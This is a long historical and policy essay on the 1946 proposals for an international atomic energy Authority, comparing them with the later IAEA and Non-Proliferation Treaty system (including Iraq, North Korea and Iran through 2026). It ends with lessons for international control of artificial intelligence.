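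If a national court issued the warrants, a government that controlled its judges could delay a search until it had moved the evidence. If an international court issued them, foreign judges would be authorising searches of Soviet army bases. Either way, requiring warrants did little to address the Soviet fear that inspectors on lawful visits would find targets for American bombers.

### Plants, electricity and quotas

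The Authority would have supplied a lot of electricity within national economies, but each host government would have chosen the site and decided how to distribute the electricity. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also proposed that the charter set basic policies on price, to give reasonable assurance that the Authority would charge fairly.

The harder decision was how much production plant each country could have. A plant that makes fuel for power stations also makes material for bombs, so limiting one limits the other. The Authority would therefore have had to make energy policy for security reasons. Suppose the treaty allowed four groups of countries a million kilowatts of production plant each, to keep them in strategic balance. If one group was short of coal and wanted three million, the Authority would have to refuse, or build another two million for each of the other groups whether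 they needed the power or not.

The consultants did not propose numerical quotas, though they suggested that the charter might limit the Authority's freedom to change the national distribution of raw materials in its early years. The UNAEC's second report went further, proposing that the treaty set production quotas and the principles for distributing plants, which the agency would have to follow. It also proposed that comparable deposits in different countries be used up at similar rates, so that no country would be left with most of the remaining ore.

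Quotas in the treaty would have limited the agency's power, because its officials could not have cut off a country they disliked. But governments had agreed to have quotas without agreeing what they should be. A delegate told the Assembly's political committee in 1948 that no solution had been found for where to put plants or how to distribute quotas, according to a United Nations record. The quotas would also have been hard to change. If demand for electricity had doubled in one country, its government would have needed its rivals' consent to build more plants.

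There was no atomic power in 1946, so none of this affected anybody's electricity. The Authority's importance would have grown with the industry. The consultants expected the Authority's own plants to supply about half of all atomic power. France now gets roughly two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear reactors. Under the consultants' scheme, a country in that position would have bought about a third of its electricity from the Authority and generated another third with fuel leased from it. The Authority would have been one of the most powerful institutions in that country's economy, even though its charter covered only atomic energy.

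### The Soviet objection

Gromyko told the Security Council in February 1947 that the UNAEC's work had been useful in clarifying the attitudes of individual states (UN Security Council, 1947). On 5 March, he told the Council that international ownership would let the control agency interfere in states' economies. He expected the agency to have a majority that might take one-sided decisions and whose goodwill the Soviet people could not count on. The Soviet Union, he said, could not hand the fate of its economy to such a body. Andrei Vyshinsky, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, later told the General Assembly that the majority was proposing an international trust, which the United States would dominate through its votes.

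The Soviet Union had grounds to object that the authority would interfere with its economy, but it exaggerated the danger. The Soviet government ran the economy by central plan and hoped to use atomic power in it, so an outside body that decided how much fissionable material the country could have would have held a veto over part of that plan. The Soviet Union also had reason to expect to be outvoted, since it and its allies had about six of the fifty-five votes in the General Assembly at the end of 1946. However, the authority would not have controlled the country's plentiful coal, oil and water power, and atomic power would have taken many years to matter much.

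The majority replied that the agency would hold the materials in trust for all the signatories and could not treat them as its own. They also said that the treaty would fix the quotas and the main policies, so the Soviet government could negotiate these before it signed. In its third report, the UNAEC added that it saw no alternative to nations voluntarily sharing their sovereignty in this field.

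The reply about the treaty was the strongest, because it offered to remove the most important economic decisions from the agency's control. Yet the majority was asking the Soviet Union to accept the principle of international ownership before anyone had negotiated the terms meant to make it tolerable. The agency would also have needed some discretion over the timing of repairs, the delivery of fuel and much else, which a hostile majority could have used to cause trouble.

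Governments friendlier to the plan also disliked international ownership. Vijaya Lakshmi Pandit of India, which had large deposits of thorium, supported the majority's proposals in substance. But she objected to international ownership of materials that could produce atomic energy while oil and other fuels stayed in private hands without international control. She thought full inspection and control of production would be enough. Another delegate suggested that a fair system of quotas for raw materials and fuel could replace international ownership and end the deadlock.

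Inspection plus quotas would have given the agency less control over atomic activities. The technical objection was that inspectors could not yet account reliably for material at separation and extraction plants, so a government that owned such a plant could exceed its quota undetected. This was a good reason for international management of those plants, but a weaker one for international ownership of ore, which the UNAEC had not considered essential in its first report. By August 1947, however, seven governments supported an agency that would own all atomic ores and fuels, according to the newspaper article *Seven States Agree on Plan*. Under the second report, the agency would have owned ore only once it left the ground, so the deposits would have stayed national.

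### Who would move the line between safe and dangerous work?

The boundary of the Authority's monopoly depended on technology, and the consultants expected it to move. Barnard and colleagues wanted the charter to define the clearest cases on each side. For the rest, they named three possible decision-makers but did not choose among them:

- individual nations, whose approval some changes might require;
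- a United Nations organ such as the Security Council;
- the Authority itself, by administrative decision.

Requiring every nation to approve a change would have protected states from an expanding Authority, but it would also have let any government that was quietly developing a new technique block the change. The Security Council could have acted faster, but the great powers could have blocked changes with their vetoes. The Authority would have been the fastest and best informed of the three, but it would have been deciding the extent of its own power, and its staff would have had an obvious interest in calling more things dangerous.

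The consultants wrote that no agency deserved confidence unless it was qualified to keep re-examining the line between safe and dangerous activities. But experts do not need the power to take over a reactor to determine whether it could produce bomb material. The charter could have let the Authority suspend a newly dangerous activity at once, for perhaps six months, while another body decided whether to make the change permanent. This would have prevented governments from using the delay to make bombs and the Authority from enlarging its monopoly alone.

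The Authority's powers would probably have grown. The plutonium made in denatured uranium fuel was one reason to extend its monopoly, and new ways of enriching uranium were another. The consultants' list covered enrichment only "by any methods now known to us". Centrifuges need strong metals, precise bearings and fast motors, which other industries also use, so an authority that wanted early warning of a secret centrifuge plant would have had to watch parts of those industries too. The spread of technology could have led it to do this even if it did not want more power for its own sake.

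The seven governments' proposals gave the agency the final decision on what military research to outlaw. This was a considerable power because many discoveries in physics and chemistry have some military use, and scientists would have had to trust the agency to allow most of the research behind them.

### Keeping track of scientists

The disappearance of a small group of specialists from their usual laboratories can reveal a secret programme. The consultants hoped the Authority would not have to check on scientists individually, as a pure inspection agency would. The Authority would have its own laboratories in several countries and exchange staff with national laboratories, so its staff would hear what others in the field were doing.

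This would have been a less oppressive way to get much the same information. An engineer advising on a reactor could notice that half the staff had left, without having to question anyone about their movements. But this would have worked only if scientists could talk freely to foreigners. Soviet scientists could not, and their government could have sent a few loyal ones to meet the Authority's staff and hidden the rest.

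The UNAEC's first report also listed periodic returns from governments among the ways of detecting secret activities. Its second report proposed banning nations and individuals from researching atomic weapons and reserving that research for the agency. Neither report proposed a general register of scientists or a licence to study physics, but the ban on weapons research would still have intruded on people's lives more than any other part of the plan. A law against owning a reactor affects very few people, but a law against working on certain questions could affect a university student with a notebook, and it would be much harder to enforce.

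### An authority without an army

The proposed authority lacked the most important power, a means of punishing a great power. Neither the consultants nor the UNAEC proposed more than guards, who could not have stopped a national army. The detailed proposals of 1947 covered research, mining, processing, production and inspection but included no such means. Baruch had also left punishment to national armies.

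If a government seized the plants on its territory, the others would be expected to seize theirs. How well this worked would have depended largely on how fast the others acted. Suppose two countries have identical plants, each of which can produce a first bomb after twelve months and another every month after that. One government seizes its plant on 1 January. The other spends two months arguing and then seizes its own. By the time the second country has its first bomb, the first has three, and it stays two ahead as long as both keep producing at the same rate.

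Two fission bombs would probably not have defeated a great power in 1946, so the delay might have been tolerable. The delay would have been far more dangerous if the violator had prepared other parts of the bomb in advance, or if the bombs had been hydrogen bombs. The Authority could not have shortened the delay, because the decision belonged to governments. It could only have raised the alarm and kept its stocks small.

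To reliably beat the Soviet or American army, an authority would have needed the strongest military in the world. Its charter might have allowed it to use that military only against atomic violations, but no state could have forced it to obey. The federalists accepted this risk because they planned to control the army through an elected world government. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants avoided it by leaving armies to states.

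Weakness would therefore have made the Authority safer for the great powers but less useful against them. Small countries would have been in a worse position. A great power could have defied the Authority and dared the others to fight, but a small country would have faced a majority that could enforce its decisions with fairly little effort. The Authority could have been too weak to protect Belgium from the Soviet Union but still strong enough to take control of Belgium's uranium in the Congo.

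### What protected states from the Authority?

The main protection against abuse by the Authority was that it would have had no army. Its plants would also have been spread over several countries and its stocks kept small, so a group of its officials could not easily have gathered enough material to threaten anyone, and they would have needed a host government to allow the attempt.

The plan also included some ordinary forms of accountability, besides oversight on the model of Congress. The consultants wanted nations to be thoroughly informed about the Authority's operations at all times and its staff to come from many countries. The American delegation developed this further in its papers for the UNAEC in 1946. As the UN Atomic Energy Commission index records, the proposals covered:

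- reports to the Security Council and other United Nations organs;
- review of the Authority's actions and decisions;
- inspection of its own plants, property and records by accredited United Nations representatives;
- its relationship with the International Court.

Inspecting the inspectors was a sensible precaution, since the Authority's staff would have known more about making bombs than anyone outside the American programme. The comparison with Congress was less convincing. Congress can control an agency because it can change the law and cut off funding. The Security Council could not have rewritten a treaty, and the Authority might not have needed outside funding for long, because it would have had income from electricity, leased fuel and by-products such as radium. That income would have made the Authority harder for any overseer to discipline.

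Voting was also a problem. If the Security Council oversaw the Authority under its usual rules, one permanent member could have vetoed action against an abusive director. If the Council decided by majority, the same majority might have controlled both the Council and the Authority, as the Soviets feared. Requiring a large majority, with some votes from each main group of states, might have reduced both dangers. The negotiators never got far enough to settle such questions.

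### Was it a singleton?

People fear that a world authority might become what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. *What Is a Singleton?* (2006) defines the term as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

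The Authority fails the first condition because a great power could have expelled its staff and taken its plants. It also fails the second because it would have had no power to tax or to change borders. It would have been the highest authority on atomic energy, but only as long as the great powers allowed it.

The Authority falls short of being a singleton for reasons other than its narrow remit. A singleton can be a democracy, a dictatorship or even a set of global norms with effective enforcement, and it need not interfere in most of life. If the Authority's members had always united to defeat any violator, however powerful, the Authority, the Council and the members' armies together would have come close to being a singleton, even if they had acted only on atomic weapons. A group that can always stop a great power from making atomic bombs can probably force it to do other things too.

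This makes the promise of a reliable but strictly limited authority hard to keep. The authority might really be limited if its members agreed only about the bomb, since they would then unite to oppose an atomic violation but not to impose a tax. But such divided members might not stay united when a violation came, especially if the violator was an ally of some of them.

### Bostrom and Deudney

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made an atomic bomb with glass, metal and a battery. A few people in every large city might then have had both the means and the wish to destroy it. Governments could have survived only by watching nearly everyone closely enough to stop an attack before it happened.

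Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments can do little to prevent crimes, the world cannot reliably solve its gravest coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that some would use almost any weapon. He concludes that the ability to stabilise such a world would require much stronger preventive policing and global governance. He does not claim to know that the hypothesis is true, and he acknowledges that both remedies could help a tyrant.

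The political scientist Daniel Deudney is more worried about the remedies. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he argues that people need protection from both anarchy, in which nobody restrains the violent, and hierarchy, in which nobody restrains the ruler. He looks for a third arrangement, "negarchy", whose members restrain one another and any central authority they create. His main example is the American union between 1787 and the Civil War, when the states kept their own militias and the federal government had only a small army. Deudney agrees that atomic weapons have made unrestrained rivalry between states too dangerous. But he would rather have states bind each other through arms control than give a world state a monopoly of force, since nobody could escape it if it turned despotic.

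The Authority had features of both approaches. Its ownership of ore and plants was the strong global governance that Bostrom thinks some technologies may require. Its scattered plants and lack of an army were closer to Deudney's mutual restraint, because others could have reacted before either a state or the Authority got far ahead.

The better approach depends largely on how many people can do the damage and how much warning they give. In 1946 only a state could make a bomb, and doing so took large plants and many months. Under those conditions, mutual restraint had a chance, and the Authority could have left ordinary people almost entirely alone. If bombs had been as easy to make as in Bostrom's example, a monopoly of uranium would have been useless. The Authority would have had to police kitchens and workshops, so its powers could not have stayed narrow.

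Mutual restraint also requires members to be roughly able to restrain each other. In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs and plants, so the Soviet Union would have had to trust American restraint until there was a balance of power. Deudney's American example also has a weakness, because the union he admires ended in a war among its members. But a critic of Bostrom can reply that a world government might fail just as badly, and that its subjects would have no outside power to help them.

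### Giving up part of sovereignty

In a lecture in May 1946, Oppenheimer said with unusual frankness that the consultants had proposed a world government in the field of atomic energy. States would renounce part of their sovereignty, he said, but only as much as the Authority needed to do its work. In November 1945 he had told the scientists at Los Alamos that control of atomic weapons could be a "pilot plant", a small trial of a new kind of international collaboration, and that the final aim was a united world without war.

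A draft General Assembly resolution later put the idea of partial renunciation more cautiously. According to a United Nations record, the draft, from the autumn of 1949, recommended that nations use their sovereign rights to agree to limit the individual exercise of those rights over atomic energy. On this view, a state that joined the Authority would be exercising its sovereignty, as it does whenever it signs a treaty. The argument is legally sound, but it did not answer the Soviet complaint about who would make decisions once the treaty was in force. That October, the five other powers consulting with the Soviet Union had reported that they put world security first, while the Soviet government put its sovereignty first.

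By January 1948, when his essay appeared in *Foreign Affairs*, Oppenheimer had lost much of his earlier hope. He wrote that while governments were developing and exploring the proposals, the basis for cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union was disappearing. The two countries had discovered deep conflicts of interest and a strong dislike of each other's way of life.

A government would have found it hard to give up sovereignty over atomic energy alone. The geologists who came to survey its uranium would have crossed the same land that its army was preparing to defend, so a quarrel over Germany or Iran was also a reason to keep them out, even if the government was willing in principle to give up control of the uranium.

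## What was built instead, and how has it performed?

Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952, nine months after the General Assembly dissolved the UNAEC. By then three countries were making so much fissionable material that no inspector could have been sure of finding all of it. Their governments largely stopped discussing a single owner for the atomic industry and looked for smaller agreements.

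On 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency to the UN General Assembly in a speech known as Atoms for Peace. Governments with atomic programmes, including the Soviet Union, would each give some uranium and fissionable material to the agency, which would store it and supply it for power, medicine and farming. Eisenhower considered it a great advantage that they could begin with small amounts before anyone had agreed on worldwide inspection. He also saw a military benefit, writing in his diary that the United States could contribute two or three times as much as the Soviets and still improve its relative position.

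The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in Vienna in 1957. It never received large stocks of nuclear material, because governments preferred to supply reactors and fuel directly to friendly countries. Its Statute lets it require a state to deposit surplus plutonium with it, a remnant of the idea of international custody, but it has never used this power. The Agency promoted peaceful uses of atomic energy and audited them. At first it audited only the plants and materials that governments had agreed to submit. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that the Agency did not inspect.

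The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since March 1970, extended safeguards to all nuclear material in most countries. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. They promise not to help others get the bomb and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy, which many governments read as a right to enrich uranium. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

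The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed that one international body own the ore, run the plants and watch for cheating. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states and companies own the ore and run the plants, the International Atomic Energy Agency audits nuclear material, and five governments keep their weapons.

| | The proposed Authority | The Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Controls the world's uranium and thorium, and usually owns the fissionable material it makes | Owns almost nothing; ore, plants and fuel belong to states and companies |
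| Operation | Runs all dangerous plants and licenses the rest | Runs no reactors or enrichment plants |
| Inspection | Mostly a by-product of running plants and surveying for ore | A main task: checks the accounts that states keep |
| Access | Surveys national territory; can enter suspect sites, possibly with a warrant | Visits declared sites, and more places if the state has accepted an extra protocol |
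| Enforcement | Under Baruch's version, penalties that no state can veto, carried out by national governments | Reports violations to the Security Council, where the veto applies |
| Existing bombs | The United States disposes of its bombs once controls are working | Five states keep theirs and promise to negotiate |

The system built instead is much closer to the Soviet proposals of June 1947 than to the Baruch Plan, except that Gromyko wanted a ban on the bomb first.

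### How the inspectors work

A country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the kind the treaty requires, keeps accounts of its nuclear material much as a bank keeps accounts of money. For each plant and period, inspectors check the sum

M = (B + R) − (S + E)

*B* is the stock at the beginning, *R* is what the plant received, *S* is what it shipped out, and *E* is the measured stock at the end. *M* is the material unaccounted for. If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships 50 kg and measures 89 kg at the end, 1 kg is unaccounted for. The inspectors have to decide whether measurement error could explain the gap.

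The International Atomic Energy Agency judges how much a gap in nuclear material accounts matters by the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might make a first bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The Agency sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, so some critics consider the thresholds too high. The Agency also aims to detect a diversion before a state could turn the material into a weapon. It therefore checks separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium about once a month, but low-enriched uranium about once a year.

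The accounts are least reliable at plants that handle plutonium in bulk, as the UNAEC found in 1946. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to extract about eight tonnes of plutonium a year. An error of 1 per cent would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors reduce this problem by measuring more often and by using cameras, seals and their own instruments, which anyone falsifying the accounts would also have to defeat.

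The basic system barely covers mines, because full accounting starts only when uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel. A state that accepts the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that the Agency introduced in 1997, also reports its mines, its nuclear research and its factories for centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit such places at short notice and take swabs, which can reveal traces of enriched uranium years after the material was there.

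According to the IAEA (2025), its staff carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states that year, 137 of which had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. It concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in only 75 of these states. For 61 others, it could reach that conclusion only for the material they had declared. The IAEA needs time and a good deal of evidence to rule out undeclared nuclear work in a whole country, so the narrower conclusion does not mean that it suspected those states of cheating.

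If inspectors find a serious problem, the Agency's 35-country Board of Governors votes on whether the state has broken its agreement. No government has a veto on the Board. If the Board finds a violation, the Statute obliges it to report this to the Security Council, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). The Council can impose sanctions only if nine members vote for them and no permanent member vetoes them, so a great power can block sanctions even though it cannot block the Board's public finding.

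### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Iraq was the clearest confirmation of the 1946 consultants' argument that inspecting nationally owned plants could not give security. During the 1980s, inspectors visited its declared reactors about twice a year and found the accounts in order, while Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium by several methods. One was an electromagnetic method that the Americans had used at Oak Ridge during the Second World War and later declassified. Some of the secret work was done at the reactor site, in buildings that the inspectors did not routinely enter. The world learned how large the programme was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

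The Security Council then gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in Iraq, and over the next few years they found and dismantled the programme. In early 2003 they reported no evidence that Iraq had revived it. The United States and Britain invaded anyway, and American search teams later confirmed the inspectors' finding. Inspections with nearly unlimited access therefore worked, but the inspectors had that access because Iraq had lost a war and was under an embargo.

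Inspectors found early on that North Korea had misreported its plutonium production. The country joined the treaty in 1985 but admitted inspectors only in 1992, when it declared that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. Chemical analysis showed that it had done so several times and probably had more plutonium than it declared. The Agency asked to inspect two waste sites, but North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it froze its plutonium production and let inspectors monitor the freeze. The agreement collapsed in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

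Other governments had thirteen years of warning about North Korea, much more than the one year the consultants had hoped for, but did not stop it. In 1994 American officials considered bombing its reactor and decided the risk of war was too great. An Authority without an army would have had the same problem.

Exiles exposed Iran's secret work in 2002 by revealing the Natanz enrichment plant. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Cites Iran on Safeguards Failures* reported that the Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 by 22 votes to 1. The Board referred Iran to the Security Council the following February. After years of sanctions, Iran agreed in 2015 to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and to accept unusually close monitoring. The inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it kept to the limits. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the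 limits the next year. By 2021 it was enriching to 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons.

Iran enriched uranium openly, while inspectors weighed the product. The inspectors could measure how close Iran was getting to a bomb, but governments still argued over whether it had a right to enrich at all. Iran is the best evidence for the Acheson–Lilienthal Report's proposed ban on national enrichment plants. Under that ban, the plant at Natanz would itself have been a violation, and other governments could have objected on that ground as soon as they learned of it.

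The consultants were right that inspectors would miss secret plants if they could look only where governments let them. But the consultants did not foresee how much inspectors could learn from a few samples, and the inspectors' later failures had more to do with how governments responded to warnings.

### Why so few countries have the bomb

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine countries have them: the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty; India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined it; and North Korea, which left. Far more countries could have built bombs if they had decided to. No state is known to have made a bomb from material under comprehensive safeguards without first expelling the inspectors.

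South Africa built six bombs in secret, using uranium from an enrichment plant that the Agency did not inspect. It dismantled them around 1990, joined the treaty in 1991 and disclosed the program in 1993. Inspectors studied the plant's operating records and found them consistent with the amount of highly enriched uranium South Africa had declared. The accounting was difficult and succeeded largely because the government cooperated.

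South Africa disarmed because Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the white government was preparing to give up power. Inspection did not cause the disarmament, but it made it believable to other countries. That mattered because a government gains less from giving up its bombs if its neighbours think it has hidden one.

Alliances probably explain more of the restraint elsewhere. West Germany and Japan had the industry to build bombs but relied on American protection. South Korea and Taiwan also depended on the United States, which pressed them to end their weapons programmes. A scientist working for the CIA provided the crucial information about Taiwan's programme, even though the IAEA was inspecting the country. Sweden had mostly given up its plans before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect.

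Deterrence has given allies under American protection less need for their own bombs, but it has also given threatened countries without a protector more reason to build them. India wanted a deterrent against China, and Pakistan then wanted one against India.

The effect of inspection is hard to measure, because the countries that accept it most readily are often those that least want the bomb. It probably helped most where two rivals were already inclined to stop. Argentina and Brazil both had secret enrichment programmes, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's plants. Without inspection, each would have had to trust the other's word, and a false rumour might have restarted the competition. Alliances and national interests seem to have done more than inspection to decide which countries wanted the bomb, while inspection helped countries that didn't want it to remain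 without it.

### International ownership on a small scale

A few organisations have revived parts of the consultants' plan. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, dates from 1957, and its founding treaty makes the Community the owner of the fissionable material in its members' civil programmes. But the treaty also gives the companies that hold the material an unlimited right to use and consume it if they obey the safeguards. A power company therefore treats its fuel much as if it owned it, and legal ownership gives the Community little of the control that the Authority would have had. Euratom has a supply agency that can conclude contracts for nuclear fuel, but in practice companies negotiate most deals themselves. Euratom's inspectors also check the accounts, which has probably mattered more than legal ownership.

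Urenco goes further by dividing ownership of its enrichment plants among several parties. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges together. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of the company, and German utilities own the rest. A committee of the three governments supervises the company and has to agree on major decisions. If one government wanted to use a plant for weapons, it would have to hide this from its partners or break with them openly. Still, each plant stands in one country, which could seize it, as a host country could have seized the Authority's plants.

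Urenco also shows a risk of international cooperation. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan worked for one of its Dutch subcontractors in the 1970s and took centrifuge designs home. Pakistan used them to enrich uranium for bombs, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iran's first centrifuges at Natanz were based on those designs. The Authority would also have employed scientists from many countries, and would have had to stop them from taking designs home.

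The Agency owns a fuel bank in Kazakhstan that holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to fill one large power reactor. The bank opened in 2017 and received the uranium in 2019. A country can buy from the bank if its normal supply fails for political reasons and its safeguards record is in order. The bank is meant to give governments less reason to build their own enrichment plants.

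The fuel bank is the nearest thing to Eisenhower's original proposal, though it is very small. It can reassure a government worried about its fuel supply, but it does not ban enrichment and can do little about a government that wants enrichment for prestige or as a step towards a bomb.

### Iran since the strikes of 2025

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board again found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. By November, inspectors were back at many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025), but a second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought new strikes.

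In September 2026 France, Germany, Britain and the United States said that Iran had given the Agency no information about its declared plants or material since June, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). Iran had also not revealed the exact location of its fourth declared enrichment plant, in Isfahan. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September. But on 13 November the Agency reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

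Most of the concern is about uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The Agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of it before the first strikes, containing up to about 265 kg of uranium-235. At the significant quantity of 25 kg per bomb, that is enough for a little over ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The Agency believes more than 200 kg is still at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Nobody outside Iran has verified what happened to the rest.

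The IAEA Board was slow to refer Iran to the UN Security Council. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) counts three occasions when the Board put off doing so. The Board referred Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against and can veto any new sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility", according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

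The Council resolution that accompanied the 2015 agreement with Iran included a way round the veto. Any party to the agreement could complain of serious violations, and the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote, so the veto would help restore the sanctions instead of blocking them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result. The procedure is perhaps the closest anyone has come to the veto-free penalties Baruch wanted, and its outcome supports his critics' view that a voting rule cannot make great powers enforce a punishment they oppose.

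Iran blames the attacks for the loss of access. The Western governments argued in September that safeguards obligations apply in all circumstances, and that the Agency saw no technical or safety reason to stay away from the sites. They pressed Iran again at the Board on 19 November (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*). Ten days later Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, argued that the Agency cannot demand inspections while refusing to condemn strikes on the sites (The Times of Israel, 2026, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*).

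Iran's legal argument is weak, since the agreement does not lapse when someone attacks a plant, but its fear is easier to understand. Inspectors who established where the remaining uranium was would also reveal to Iran's enemies what to bomb, which is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. Other governments may also conclude from the attacks that inspection does not protect a plant from bombing. But Iran had concealed nuclear work long before June 2025, so the attacks explain only part of its secrecy.

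### Arsenals and the 2026 review conference

The world had an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, compared with about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, divides them as follows:

| Country | Position under the treaty | Estimated warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Nuclear-weapon state | 5,420 |
| United States | Nuclear-weapon state | 5,042 |
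| China | Nuclear-weapon state | 620 |
| France | Nuclear-weapon state | 370 |
| Britain | Nuclear-weapon state | 225 |
| India | Never joined | 190 |
| Pakistan | Never joined | 170 |
| Israel | Never joined | 90 |
| North Korea | Announced its withdrawal in 2003 | 60 |

The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old ones. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the number available for use rose by about 130 in a year, to 9,745. New START, the last treaty limiting Russian and American arsenals, expired in February 2026. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) also reports that Germany and other European countries want to supplement American nuclear protection with French and British arrangements. Their interest suggests that alliances are still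 a large part of why such countries don't want their own bombs.

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty meet about every five years to review it. The conference that ended on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to produce no agreed outcome. The immediate cause was a dispute over a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports, citing diplomats, that the United States insisted on criticising Iran in the text, and that Iran objected both to this and to the removal of language condemning the attacks on its plants. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), another dispute might have prevented agreement anyway, since Russia was also resisting text on North Korea's weapons.

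The nuclear-weapon states disagreed about much else but worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the review conference's draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists references to no first use, a successor to New START and a halt to producing bomb material among the passages that negotiators cut or weakened. The final draft, which the conference did not adopt, asked these governments for little more than dialogue.

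The Non-Proliferation Treaty's legal obligations remain in force even though its 2026 review conference failed to agree on a final document. Conferences in 1980, 1990 and 2005 also ended without one, and most members went on accepting inspections, so the 2026 failure is weak evidence that the system is about to collapse. The longer record is more worrying, because countries without the bomb accepted permanent inspection partly in return for a promise of disarmament, and more than fifty years later all five nuclear-weapon states are modernising their arsenals.

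## What lessons have been drawn for controlling artificial intelligence?

Some researchers think artificial intelligence (AI) could become as dangerous as the atomic bomb, and a few of them have studied the events of 1946 for guidance on controlling it. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their history of the Baruch Plan for this purpose. They chose the plan because it is a rare case of great powers discussing how to avoid an arms race in a new technology, and because influential Americans seriously considered giving up their country's monopoly. They think the next best comparison is with the attempts before 1945 to put aviation under international control.

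### How governments handled a new danger

The Baruch Plan became American policy within ten months of Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that proposals that normally sound extreme can be taken seriously when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and people feel that ordinary politics has failed. They advise anyone seeking international control to recruit hard-headed officials as well as idealists, but to expect the officials' support to be weak. They also suggest seeking allies among officials near retirement, who may want a legacy and have little to lose. Stimson is their main example, but his case also shows the weakness of the idea, since he presented his proposal on his last day in office and could not go on fighting for it.

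Secrecy probably did more damage than most people realise. Groves controlled what others could know, which made his forecast of a long American monopoly hard to challenge. Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard disagreed, but the project's secrecy rules kept them from arguing their case. Secrecy also hampered the armed forces. A January 1946 war plan called for 196 atomic bombs, half of them in reserve, for use against seventeen Soviet cities, but the United States had only about seven bombs at the end of that year.

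In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe listed the unusual openness of AI research among the differences from 1946. The leading AI companies now publish much less about how they build their best models. Governments may therefore come to depend, as Truman did, on forecasts from people whose evidence few others can check.

Zaidi and Dafoe also want technical experts to take politics more seriously. Writing the Acheson–Lilienthal report required a physicist, yet officials often dismissed the scientists as naive. The diplomat George Kennan called them politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens". Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that experts may do more good by shaping political discussion than by doing slightly more research. The scientists of 1946 learned to lobby Congress, but they spent most of that effort on the American atomic commission, so they needed better priorities as well as political skill.

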